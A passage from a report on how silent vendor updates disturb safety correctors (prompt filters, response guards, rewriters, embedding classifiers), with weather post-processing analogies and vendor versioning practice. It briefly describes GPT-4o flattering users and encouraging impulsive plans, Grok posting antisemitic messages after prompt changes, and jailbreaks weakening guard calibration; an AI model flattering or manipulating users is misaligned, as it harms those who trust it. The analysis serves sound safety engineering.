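With an upgrade every two years, the best window is about 47 days if each upgrade shifts the bias by 2 degrees, but 187 days if it shifts the bias by only half a degree. A service that expects small changes should therefore use a longer window, which adapts more slowly but gives a steadier estimate. Real forecast errors also tend to persist from one day to the next, so 30 days contain less information than 30 independent cases, which is another reason for a longer window.

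The calculation leaves out the seasons. A 30-day window in April contains mostly March weather, while a record of several years includes earlier Aprils. A correction with several coefficients also needs more data than one that estimates a single average.

These considerations may explain a result from a 2020 study by Lang and colleagues, which Primo and colleagues summarise. Lang's group tested ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which adjusts both the average and the spread of an ensemble. Training on several years of data, regardless of model changes, gave better forecasts than training on a sliding window of the most recent days. Demaeyer and Vannitsem think this may be a reason to question the need for reforecasts, but add that reforecasts still help with rare events and longer-range forecasts.

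Shorter training windows remain common, partly because a large training set is hard to store and process before the forecast is due. Vannitsem and colleagues say services typically favour a rolling period for this reason.

### A rolling correction on an AI weather model

An Australian study tested a sliding window on a much bigger change than an ordinary upgrade. In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) applied the Bureau of Meteorology's existing correction system, IMPROVER, to the European Centre's AI model, a neural network that doesn't solve the equations of physics. They converted the model's output to a grid that IMPROVER could read but changed none of the settings or processing steps.

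They did refit the coefficients. For every grid point and lead time, IMPROVER estimated the bias from the AI model's own forecasts over the previous 30 days. It then adjusted the probabilities. To adjust the chance of exceeding a given temperature, for example, it sorted the past forecasts into seven groups by that chance and compared the average chance in each group with how often the temperature was exceeded. Thirty days of data from one grid point would be too little for this step, so IMPROVER pooled the data from all grid points.

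The test covered temperature, dew point and wind speed from March to July 2024, with results checked against data from 569 weather stations. Correction improved the AI model's forecasts about as much as those of the European Centre's two conventional models. In some cases, a corrected forecast was as accurate as an uncorrected one made more than a day later.

The result shows that the same fitting procedure works on a very different model, but the researchers didn't test whether coefficients learned from a conventional model would have suited the AI one. They also excluded the first month from their results because the 30-day history was incomplete. A service that switched models without a parallel run would have to issue forecasts during that month.

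Some bias remained even after the window was full. IMPROVER treats a gridded estimate of the weather as the truth, and this estimate has its own errors when compared with the stations. The correction is also less current at long range. For a ten-day forecast, the newest forecast in the window was issued at least ten days earlier, because the service has to wait for the weather to happen. For the first ten days after an upgrade, the ten-day correction is therefore based only on the old model's forecasts. An operator whose reviewers take two weeks to label responses would face the same kind of delay.

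### Recording the model version

A service can also keep its whole archive and mark which version produced each forecast. It adds a predictor v, which is 0 before the change and 1 after it:

ô = c₀ + c₁x + c_v·v

If the old model was 2 degrees too cold and the new one is half a degree too cold, then c₀ = 2 and c_v = −1.5. We use data from both versions to estimate c₁, which needs more data than a simple average does. But only cases from the new version can determine c_v, so the indicator doesn't help on the first day.

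In a linear equation, this indicator can only shift the forecasts by a constant. If the upgrade also changes how much the forecasts vary, the equation needs another term, v multiplied by x, to give each version its own slope. A neural network can learn this interaction without a separate term.

Primo and colleagues used such indicators for wind gusts at 170 German stations, one for each of the main changes in 2017, 2018 and 2021. They then compared two sets of neural networks on forecasts from July 2022 to June 2023. One set was trained only on data from the model introduced in February 2021, with about 83,000 cases per network. The other used data going back to March 2017, with about 324,000 cases per network. They ran a similar comparison for 2020, using training data from either 2010 or 2017 onward.

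The longer records generally gave slightly better forecasts of whether gusts would exceed 25 knots. Adding the latest observed gusts as predictors helped more, and made a clear difference in the first few hours. All the networks had version indicators, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the longer records' benefit depends on them.

EMOS gave the opposite result. In preliminary tests, it worked better when trained only on data since the latest update than when trained on a longer record with indicators, even though this left an average of only 585 cases per equation. EMOS has few coefficients, so it gains little from extra data, and a simple indicator may not capture everything that an upgrade changes. This result may not contradict Lang's, because Lang's group compared the long record with a window of recent days, not with all the data since an update.

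The German weather service's own regression method combined an indicator with blending. After the 2021 change, it counted every case from the new model twice. Primo and colleagues checked the neural networks' training on a random 20% of cases, whereas an earlier study had used the final year. This gave each model version a balanced share of the cases used for training and for checking.

### Calculating the new coefficients

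Demaeyer and Vannitsem's method for avoiding reruns is based on response theory, a branch of physics that calculates how a small change to a system alters its average behaviour. Let y be the state of the simulated atmosphere and F the old model's equations, so that dy/dt = F(y). The upgrade adds a known term Ψ:

dy/dt = F(y) + Ψ(y)

Now let δ be the difference between the new forecast and the old one. It starts at zero, because both begin from the same conditions. While it remains small, it follows

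dδ/dt = F′(y)·δ + Ψ(y)

where F′ describes how the old model makes small differences grow or shrink. The service solves this equation along many of the old model's forecasts and averages the results. Adding the average δ to the old model's average forecast gives an estimate of the new model's average, and a similar step gives its variance. From these the service can calculate the new slope and intercept.

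The simplified atmosphere has two layers and 20 variables. In the friction experiment, the "real" atmosphere had a friction coefficient of 0.10, the old model used 0.12 and the new one 0.11. The old correction failed completely on the new model, even though the upgrade was small. The upgrade had halved the error in the friction coefficient, so this result fits the break-even point described earlier. For forecasts up to about four days ahead, the calculated correction coefficients performed almost as well as ones fitted to the new model's own forecasts. Beyond that, even a properly fitted correction no longer improved the forecasts.

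The practical case for the method is weaker. In the same simplified atmosphere, 20 forecasts from the new model were enough to estimate the coefficients well, so running a small set of reforecasts was simpler. The method also requires a linearised version of the old model and an exact mathematical expression for the change. Beyond two or three days, a few extreme values of δ begin to dominate the average, and the number of forecasts needed to cancel them out grows exponentially. Demaeyer and Vannitsem leave open whether a working weather service could use the method.

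### What each remedy requires

The table ranks the remedies from least to most demanding for a service that doesn't control the weather model.

| Remedy | Notice of the change | Access to the new model | Old data | Knowledge of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | None | Live forecasts | None once the window has refilled | None |
| Version indicator | The date, even if learned later | Live forecasts | Several years of forecasts and observations | Which version made each forecast |
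| Blending | The date; several weeks' warning to be ready on the first day | Live forecasts, or a parallel run before the switch | Totals from the old version | Which version made each forecast |
| Reforecasts | Enough time to run them before the switch | The ability to run it on past dates | Past starting conditions and observations | None |
| Response theory | Enough time for the calculation | None | Past forecasts and observations, and a linearised old model | The exact change to the equations |

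A sliding window is the only method that doesn't require anyone to notice the change, but it adapts slowly. An operator who learns the date of a silent update, even weeks later, can sort the stored responses by version and then use an indicator or blending. Reforecasts rank low because few weather services can run another centre's model on past dates. However, an operator can send old prompts to a vendor's new version as soon as it is available, so for language models the main expense is labelling the responses. An operator can't use response theory, because a vendor that doesn't announce an update won't supply the equations for it.

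## Choosing a corrector that depends less on one model

An operator can reduce the work each update causes by choosing a corrector that is less sensitive to updates. The main consideration is the corrector's input, because an update can change the corrector's scores only by changing that input.

| What the corrector reads | What an update leaves alone | What an update can disturb |
|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt | The score of every prompt | How many harmful answers the filter prevents, and how many it lets through |
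| The response, to score it | The score of any given text | The mix of texts, and so both error rates |
| The response, to rewrite it | The rewriter's parameters | Whether the answers resemble its training data, and whether its edits still help |
| The model's internal activations | The classifier's parameters | The numbers that represent a text, even if the text stays the same |

### Filters that read only the prompt

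A prompt filter decides whether a user's message reaches the upstream model. The same message gets the same score before and after the vendor updates that model, so the filter keeps its error rates on prompts. Perfect prog has the same advantage in weather forecasting but, like the filter, can't correct mistakes that were never in its training data.

An update may still change how much the filter is needed. Suppose the filter blocks 500 prompts a day, and the old version would have given harmful answers to 150 of them. If the new version would refuse all but 30 of those 150, the filter still blocks the same 500 prompts, but the share of blocks that prevent a harmful answer falls from 30% to 6%. If the new version instead complies with requests that the old one refused and the filter lets through, more harmful answers reach users while the filter's scores stay the same. In a long conversation,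 the filter may also read the model's earlier answers, in which case an update does affect its scores.

Prompt filters also become less reliable over time for reasons unrelated to the upstream model. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on curated harmless prompts may give a very different false-positive rate on real users' messages. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research in which deployed filters' miss rates rose over several months as attackers changed their methods.

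A prompt is also weak evidence when someone has disguised a request. In tests with jailbreak attacks, Liu and colleagues found that guard models' probabilities were generally less accurate for prompts than for responses. WildGuard, an open guard model, had an F1 score of 92.8 on the prompts, but its calibration error was 34.9%. They suggest this is probably because an attack makes the prompt look stranger than the response.

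### Guards that read the response

After the vendor updates the model, a guard still gives an identical exchange the same score, but the new version writes different responses, and even a change of wording can change the score. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six open guards on responses that a language model had reworded without changing their meaning. In one example, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

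When a guard was confident that the original response was safe, at least one rewording reversed the verdict in 0.06% to 0.8% of cases, depending on the guard. At the highest rate, about 800 of the 99,800 harmless responses a day in the running example would be reversed, nearly as many as the 998 that the corrector already flags by mistake. A single change of style would probably reverse fewer, because the study counted a case if any one of several rewordings changed the verdict. When a guard was confident that the original was unsafe, reversals were far more common, at 36% to 75%.

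Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give similar scores to all rewordings of the same response, which requires no human labels. Reversals fell by about 58% on average, and accuracy on a standard safety test rose slightly. The training worked less well for styles it hadn't included, such as legalese and pirate talk. When responses that the guards had confidently rated safe were reworded in those styles, reversals rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for the larger Llama Guard and from 18.9% to 26.9% for the larger Granite Guardian.

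An update can change much more than wording. The closest evidence on how a guard handles such changes comes from testing it on responses from several models. In Liu and colleagues' ten-model comparison, guards trained on many models' responses gave more consistent verdicts.

| Guard | Source of training responses | F1, lowest to highest | Calibration error, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | Llama models | 44.4 to 74.6 | 10.5% to 49.4% |
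| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | Mistral | 31.2 to 89.3 | 22.2% to 40.8% |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | Mistral | 33.3 to 83.3 | 17.4% to 36.3% |
| HarmBench-Llama | Many models | 70.6 to 100 | 6.4% to 26.7% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | Many models | 80.0 to 100 | 3.0% to 30.1% |
| WildGuard | Many models | 80.0 to 94.5 | 9.2% to 37.3% |

WildGuard's F1 varied by 14.5 points across the ten models, compared with 58 points for Aegis-Guard-Defensive. The two HarmBench guards had an unfair advantage because their developers checked them on the same test set during training. WildGuard is therefore the more convincing case, though the guards differ in more than the variety of their training data.

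Variety improved the probabilities less than the verdicts. WildGuard's average calibration error was about 20%, lower than Aegis-Guard-Defensive's 31%, but it varied more from one model to another. An operator who reads a guard's scores as probabilities can't assume they will be as well calibrated after an update, even if the verdicts stay as accurate.

The dependence on the upstream model also appears in the more recent *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares four safety classifiers with human labels on responses from four open models. For undisguised harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. The gap between these figures is more informative than their level, which is low partly because people labelled only responses that another classifier had already flagged, leaving out the easy cases.

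*Safety Reconstructed* reports average calibration errors of 12.7% for Llama Guard 4 and 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard, both released since the study by Liu and colleagues. It gives results by dataset, not by the model that wrote the responses, but the errors still vary widely. Llama Guard 4's error was 3.4% on one set of responses and 27.1% on another.

Some guards also depend heavily on the prompt when they are supposed to judge the response. In another test, *Safety Reconstructed* paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The share of responses flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 points for WildGuard when the prompts were unsafe. NemoGuard, which has a separate template for judging responses, showed almost no difference. Relying on the prompt makes a guard's scores steadier through an update, but not in a useful way, because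 the guard may still flag the response when the updated model starts to refuse a dangerous request properly.

### Rewriters

A rewriter has a harder job than a guard, because it has to produce a better answer as well as recognise a bad one. For Aligner, the rewriter described earlier, let x be the question, y_o the original answer and y_c the corrected one. Training adjusts the rewriter's parameters to minimise the average of

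−log μ(y_c | y_o, x)

where μ(y_c | y_o, x) is the probability that the rewriter gives to the corrected answer after reading the question and the original. Since the original is part of the input, the rewriter can copy most of it and has to learn only what to change. Ji and colleagues call this difference the residual. They first trained the rewriter to copy answers unchanged and then to correct them. Original answers that already met their standards stayed as they were in the training data.

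A small rewriter can correct a much larger model. It should also adapt to an update better than a fixed correction, such as adding 2 degrees to every weather forecast, because a rewriter that has learned to copy good answers can make fewer edits when the updated model writes better ones.

Ji and colleagues say that a single training run is enough for any upstream model, and they tested their rewriters on 11 models. The original answers in their training data came from eight open models in the Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2 families, while GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators wrote the corrections. Six of the 11 test models had supplied original answers, two others had written corrections, and the remaining three (GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Beaver-7B) had done neither. The table shows how much the 7-billion-parameter Aligner improved harmlessness for some of the test models on two sets of safety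 questions.

| Upstream model | Supplied original answers | Gain on BeaverTails | Gain on HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Yes | 47.0% | 70.7% |
| Vicuna-33B | Yes | 55.9% | 33.6% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | Yes | 7.4% | 22.1% |
| Claude 2 | No | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4 | No | 25.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 9.3% | 7.0% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | No | 2.4% | 4.1% |

Across both datasets, the average gain was about 30% for the six models that had supplied original answers and 17% for the five that had not. All five had already had safety training, whereas Alpaca and the Vicuna models in the first group had little or none, so the rewriter had more to correct. The larger gain may therefore not be due to a closer fit between the rewriter and those six models.

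Llama2-70B-Chat's answers were safer on average than the corrections in the training data. On HarmfulQA, Aligner made them 6.6% less helpful and only 4.1% more harmless. An operator could see a similar result after an update that makes the upstream model safer.

*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a rewriter's reliance on the original answer also creates a risk, because the answer, as well as the question, may be unlike anything in the training data. To compare methods, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Aligner on pairs of worse and better answers from a public dataset, then applied it to two versions of Qwen2.5-14B, one of which had extra training on human preferences. GPT-4 judged how often each system's answers were more helpful than the dataset's preferred ones. Aligner barely changed the weaker version's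 win rate, from 61.5% to 60.4%, but cut the stronger version's from 74.5% to 60.1%.

This is close to what an operator faces when a better version replaces the model its rewriter was built for. However, the researchers were promoting a rival method, and they trained Aligner on answers that people had rejected, which may not resemble what either version of Qwen writes. Ji and colleagues used corrections of real models' answers, which match the task better.

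The rival method avoids the problem by never reading a finished answer. The upstream model proposes several candidates for the next word, and a small separate model changes their weights before the system picks one. The probability of a complete answer y is then

P_aligned(y | x) ∝ P_upstream(y | x) × Q(y | x)

where Q comes from the small model. The two models must share a vocabulary and work together at every word, so the method doesn't suit closed models, as the researchers acknowledge.

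*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a successor to Aligner, depends even more closely on the upstream model. The upstream model writes one sentence, the rewriter corrects it, and the upstream model continues from the corrected text. An update can therefore change both what the model first writes and how it responds to each correction. The operator also needs an API that accepts the beginning of an answer.

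The 2-billion-parameter Stream Aligner made Llama2-70B-Chat's answers 36.0% more harmless on a sample of BeaverTails questions, compared with a 2.4% gain from the 7-billion-parameter Aligner. Some of the sentences Stream Aligner learned to correct came from Llama2-70B-Chat, but none of the original answers in Aligner's training data did. Training on that model's sentences may explain part of the difference, though correcting sentence by sentence probably helped too.

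### Classifiers that read internal states

Silent updates are less of a risk for a corrector that reads a model's internal activations than for one that uses embeddings rented from a vendor. Customers of a closed model can't see its activations, and an operator that runs an open model itself can decide when to replace it. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a text, and an operator can train a small classifier on these lists. If the vendor changes the embedding model, the same text may get different numbers and a different score from the classifier.

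Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this kind of change. They trained linear classifiers to recognise toxic online comments from embeddings made by two small Qwen models, then added random noise to the test comments' embeddings without changing the classifiers. AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, no better than chance. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong verdicts still had confidence above 0.8.

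The noise turned the embedding by about 31°, although the paper calls it tiny and gives the angle as about 1°. Each embedding has a length of 1 and, in the paper's own calculation, 896 coordinates. The noise in each coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.02, so its total length was about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, which gives the 31° turn.

Random noise also moves each comment in its own direction, which scrambles their order. A real update makes one change to the whole model, so similar texts are more likely to move together. In Shire and Kim's main tests of real updates, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. Sahoo and colleagues also report a collapse when they added the same small vector to every embedding. This is puzzling, because adding the same vector should move all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and leave their order almost intact.

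The experiment shows that a classifier can remain confident after it has stopped working, so average confidence is a poor way to detect failure. It provides little evidence about how often real updates cause such a failure, and Sahoo and colleagues list the size of the changes in real updates among the unknowns. Their evidence doesn't fully support their advice to retrain the classifier after every update, since a real update may make the threshold inaccurate but leave the ranking intact.

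### Close fit or durability

An operator that trains its own corrector also has to decide which models' responses to train it on. Training on one version's responses can teach the corrector that version's particular faults, but this knowledge becomes less useful after the next update. If the corrector is trained on many models' responses, it has to rely on what their harmful responses have in common. It should then lose accuracy more slowly as the model is updated, but miss more of the current version's particular faults.

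Suppose that, of the 200 harmful responses a day in the running example, 150 are of kinds that many models produce and 50 are specific to the current version. Both correctors flag 1% of harmless responses.

| Harmful responses caught per day | Closely fitted corrector | Broadly trained corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 160 (80% of the common kinds, 80% of the peculiar ones) | 130 (80% and 20%) |
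| After the update | 95 (60% and 10%) | 130 (80% and 20%) |

The update replaces the faults peculiar to the old version with 50 new ones. The fitted corrector also catches fewer of the common kinds, because it learned to recognise them in the old version's style. While the fitted corrector is current, it catches 30 more harmful responses a day than the broad corrector, but once it is out of date it catches 35 fewer.

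Which one catches more over time depends on how quickly the operator can refit. Let G be the fitted corrector's daily advantage while it is current and L its daily disadvantage afterwards. If updates come every T days and refitting takes R days, the fitted corrector catches more overall when G(T − R) > L·R, or

R/T < G/(G + L)

Here the right-hand side is 30/65, or about 46%. With an update every 90 days, the operator has about 41 days to notice the change, label new responses and deploy a refitted corrector. With an update every 30 days, it has about two weeks. The calculation leaves out the cost of refitting, and that cost is another reason to prefer the broad corrector.

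The evidence for this trade-off is incomplete. WildGuard's steady verdicts suggest that broad training makes a guard more durable, but it is less clear that fitting a guard closely to one model helps it catch more. On Llama 2's responses, WildGuard had an F1 score of 80.0, while Llama-Guard, which was trained on responses from Llama models, scored 44.4. Llama-Guard was weaker on the other nine models too, so its narrow training may not be the cause. A fair test, which none of these studies ran, would train two correctors of the same design on equal amounts of data, one from a single model and one from many, and compare them before and after an update.

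An operator can get some of both benefits by starting with a broadly trained guard and fitting only the threshold, or a light adjustment to the scores, to the current model version. After an update, the operator may need to redo only that fitting. A prompt filter in front of the upstream model adds some protection that doesn't change on the day of the update.

A rewriter's training data should include answers from several vendors and from earlier versions of the upstream model, in a range of lengths and styles. It should also include plenty of good answers that need no correction, because otherwise the rewriter is more likely to spoil an improved model's answers.

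## Finding out which model the vendor is serving

An operator has to know that the vendor has changed the model before refitting the corrector. The easiest way to find out is to read the vendor's documentation, starting with what the vendor promises about the model name in each request.

### What a model name promises

Vendors distinguish snapshots from aliases in different ways. OpenAI has usually put a date in a snapshot's name, and Anthropic did the same until its Claude 4.6 models. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each undated name from that generation onward refers to one fixed version, while an undated name for an older model is an alias. So claude-opus-4-5 is an alias and claude-opus-4-6 is a snapshot, which an operator couldn't guess from the names. Google recommends "stable" names for most products, but says only that these models "usually don't change".

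| Vendor | Name | What the vendor promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-5-2025-08-07 | One version, with consistent behaviour |
| OpenAI | chat-latest | The newest model in ChatGPT, with regular changes |
| Anthropic | claude-opus-4-6 | One version, with fixed weights and configuration |
| Anthropic | claude-opus-4-5 | The newest dated snapshot of Opus 4.5 |
| Google | gemini-3.8-flash | A specific model that usually doesn't change |
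| Google | gemini-flash-latest | The newest Flash release, with two weeks' notice by email before each switch |

A vendor can change the model behind an alias often. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists five updates to chat-latest between 28 May and 24 November 2026, and recommends other models for production use. OpenAI confusingly calls chat-latest a "snapshot" in these entries and gives no dated name for the version it replaced, so customers who preferred that version can't go back to it. OpenAI did better in January, when it moved four audio aliases and named the older snapshot for each, for anyone who still needed it.

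For some models, it is unclear whether a name refers to a fixed snapshot or is an alias that can move to a new version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to lock in one version, but its list of snapshots and aliases contains only gpt-6-astra, without a date. An operator that needs a fixed version should ask OpenAI whether the model behind that name can change.

### Retirement dates and redirects

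A snapshot only postpones the change, because vendors eventually retire it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and perhaps only two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement. It doesn't always seem to give the notice it promises. On 14 October 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027.

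Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired, and recent notice periods have been close to that minimum. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has exactly 60 days' notice before its retirement on 22 January 2027. An operator that needs six weeks to label responses and refit its corrector would have 18 days to spare. Anthropic also lists the earliest date it might retire each active model, usually a year after release, so an operator can plan well before the formal notice.

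After the retirement date, a request may fail or go to another model. Anthropic returns an error. Google says its cloud platform does the same, but its separate Gemini API has redirected some requests to other models. On 8 October 2026, according to its changelog, Google deprecated gemini-3.7-flash, which it had made generally available only eight weeks earlier, and began sending requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. The same day, it redirected gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash. The changelog contains no earlier warning of either switch, though Google may have notified customers by email or on its separate deprecations page.

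An error is inconvenient, but the operator notices it at once. A redirect is harder to notice because the product keeps running, even though the corrector is receiving output from a model it wasn't tuned to.

Retirement dates also vary by host. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. An operator can therefore keep using a model for longer by moving to another host. It would still need to check its corrector after the move, because the new host may use different filters or serving software.

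### Identifiers that come back with a response

Many APIs return the name of the model that handled a request. If the operator requested an alias, the returned name may reveal the snapshot behind it. Anthropic's Models API also lets an operator look up the identifier behind an alias without generating text. A returned name that differs from the requested one is a simple sign of a redirect, but the vendor supplies the name, and nobody outside the company can check it against the weights and filters in use.

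Some APIs also return a system fingerprint, a short code for the backend configuration. Microsoft tells customers to watch it for backend changes, but it is hard to interpret. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer describes sending four requests to gpt-3.5-turbo and getting one fingerprint three times and another once. A vendor may run several configurations side by side, so one unfamiliar code proves little. If a code that used to accompany 75% of responses disappears within a day, that is better evidence of a change. The operator can see this only if it has stored the codes.

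### Why a pinned model can still behave differently

Anthropic says it never updates the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but that the surrounding request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the software that picks each word from the model's probabilities) can change. It says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a previously stable model starts to behave differently.

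OpenAI's changelog has several examples from 2026. In February the company made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing its serving software, and said the weights were the same. In March it fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 read images and told customers they didn't need to do anything. On 25 September it fixed a worse image bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three days after releasing them, and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. An operator that calibrated its corrector on image requests during those three days would have fitted it to the bug.

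Vendors can also add their own safety checks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors some agent work for misaligned behaviour and can stop a conversation for review. If OpenAI changes how readily it stops conversations, the mix of responses that reaches a corrector may change even if the model stays the same.

The route a request takes can also matter. *The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two routes to the same model name through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many vendors. About one refusal in ten on one route, and none on the other, cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not appear in the logged system prompt. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer may have added it, and a customer can't tell which.

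### What audits of disclosure have found

Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard in August 2026 that rates how much information is disclosed by nine vendors that serve their own models and seven companies that host other developers' models. It has 29 questions on subjects such as version names, changelogs, model retirement and safety evaluations, plus four more for hosts. Most answers score 0 or 1, some score up to 3, and the maximum total for a vendor is 37.

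One author scored the vendors using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source and a quotation for every score. The other author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. Where every vendor scored zero, they searched for counterexamples.

| What Abraham and Bucknall looked for | Vendors, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 |
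| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documentation of a name that customers can pin | 5 |
| Terms that allow outside benchmarking | 3 |
| A list of the snapshots behind aliases | 2 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A way to link a served response to a safety evaluation | 0 |

Vendors scored 16.4 points on average, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The total is less useful to an operator than the individual answers, because it includes points for things that matter little to a corrector. Only two vendors flag safety-relevant changes in their changelogs, which is the most relevant result here. Vendors often fail to mention even ordinary changes in behaviour. The paper gives the number that document them as four in one place and three in another.

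GPT-5 is an example of the zero in the last row. OpenAI published detailed safety results for systems it called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while the API offered gpt-5-2025-08-07. Nothing public linked the dated name to the results. Anthropic came closest to providing a link by stating that it had evaluated the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of the dangerous-capability results were the highest scores from several internal versions, and customers still couldn't confirm that the system they were served was the one evaluated.

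Replicate had the strongest safeguard among the hosts. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code calculated from the deployed files, and keeps older versions available. An operator that records the hash can later check that it is still using the same files, so exact version control is feasible, at least for models whose weights a host can handle openly.

The scorecard has important limits. No one independently rescored the vendors, so it is unknown how often a second scorer would have agreed. Meta restricted access to its API during part of the study. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a vendor with good internal records may still score badly. Documentation also changes quickly, and these scores are already several months old.

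*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reached the same conclusion for seven developers and six hosts. None of the 13 fully connected its safety evaluations to the system it served. The study also included four small tests of live systems, one of which repeated fixed prompts for 30 days. Behaviour varied with the host, the language and the date, but the researchers couldn't pinpoint what caused the differences.

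This audit may be an earlier version of Abraham and Bucknall's work. Both describe the problem as silent updates and a missing "chain of custody", and their samples are similar in size and make-up. No published statement settles this, so it is safer not to count them as two independent confirmations.

### Three incidents from 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. On 2 May, the company said its standard evaluations and trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It also admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little detail.

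An operator following ChatGPT's release notes could have learned the date of the update immediately, but not what to look for until users began to complain over the following weekend. A corrector built to catch violent or sexual content would probably have passed most of the flattery. An operator using a dated API snapshot faced much less risk, because OpenAI made this change to ChatGPT.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* lists three occasions in 2025 when users of the social network X received a version of Grok with a modified system prompt, the instructions added to the model's input. xAI, which makes Grok, blamed employees for two and a faulty update for the third.

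- In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had added it without approval. Outsiders learned of the change only because Grok revealed its instructions when asked.
- On 14 May, an unauthorised change made Grok bring up a political topic in unrelated conversations. xAI explained this the next day and promised to publish Grok's system prompts, so outsiders could compare versions from then on.
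- On 7 July, an update to other code added outdated instructions to the bot's input, and Grok posted antisemitic messages. The update was active for 16 hours. xAI gave a full explanation on 12 July and said the fault was separate from the underlying model.

In the last two cases the bad output was public within hours, well before the explanation. All three incidents affected the bot on X, whereas operators who call a model through an API usually write their own system prompt. The incidents still show how much a few lines of text can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

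Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025 are closer to what an API customer might face. According to the company's 17 September account, the first of the three bugs began on 5 August, sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased the misrouting, which affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Once a customer's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some customers had far more trouble than average.

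Pinning the model's name did not protect against these faults. In the running example, 0.8% of traffic is 800 responses a day, too few to stand out in a chart of all 100,000. Anthropic posted shorter notices earlier in September, but the full explanation came six weeks after the first bug. Anthropic said that its evaluations had failed to show the problem clearly and that privacy rules had limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to investigate. An operator that had stored its responses could at least have re-examined, in September, those from the affected dates.

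### What the law requires vendors to tell their customers

The most relevant law is the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required the provider of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limits, and to keep that documentation up to date. It must include the release date, the acceptable-use policy and, where relevant, the versions of related software. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

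A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, commits vendors that sign its transparency chapter to updating their documentation after relevant changes and keeping earlier versions for ten years. If a company building on the model asks for further information that it needs, these vendors should normally supply it within 14 days. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

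Neither the Act nor the code sets a notice period for model changes or requires vendors to keep the old version running alongside the new one. Abraham and Bucknall add that the rules depend on terms that they don't clearly define, such as "material" change, and mostly concern the model itself. The Commission's guidelines set a threshold for substantial modifications, but it is based on computing power and mainly suits further training. A new filter or system prompt uses almost no computing power, yet it could invalidate a corrector's operating point.

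Abraham and Bucknall propose more specific triggers. A large shift in capabilities or refusals would require a new safety evaluation, while a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. Any change to a component such as a filter, system prompt or routing rule would require a logged disclosure within a fixed time. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations and warn that vendors might learn to keep the test results steady while behaviour changes in ways the tests don't measure.

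### Why vendors change systems quickly and say little

Some fast changes benefit operators. If someone discovers a prompt that defeats a model's safety training, customers would rather have a new filter that afternoon than after 60 days' notice, and describing the filter in detail could help attackers get around it. Few customers would have wanted OpenAI to leave its image bug in place while they prepared for the fix.

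Cost and capacity matter too. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, and Google gave a similar reason in September 2026 for closing its Gemini 2.5 models to new users. Vendors adjust their serving software constantly, and a notice for every adjustment would make the few important ones easy to miss. Abraham and Bucknall expect vendors to resist stricter disclosure rules because these would add compliance costs, expose them to audits and reduce their flexibility.

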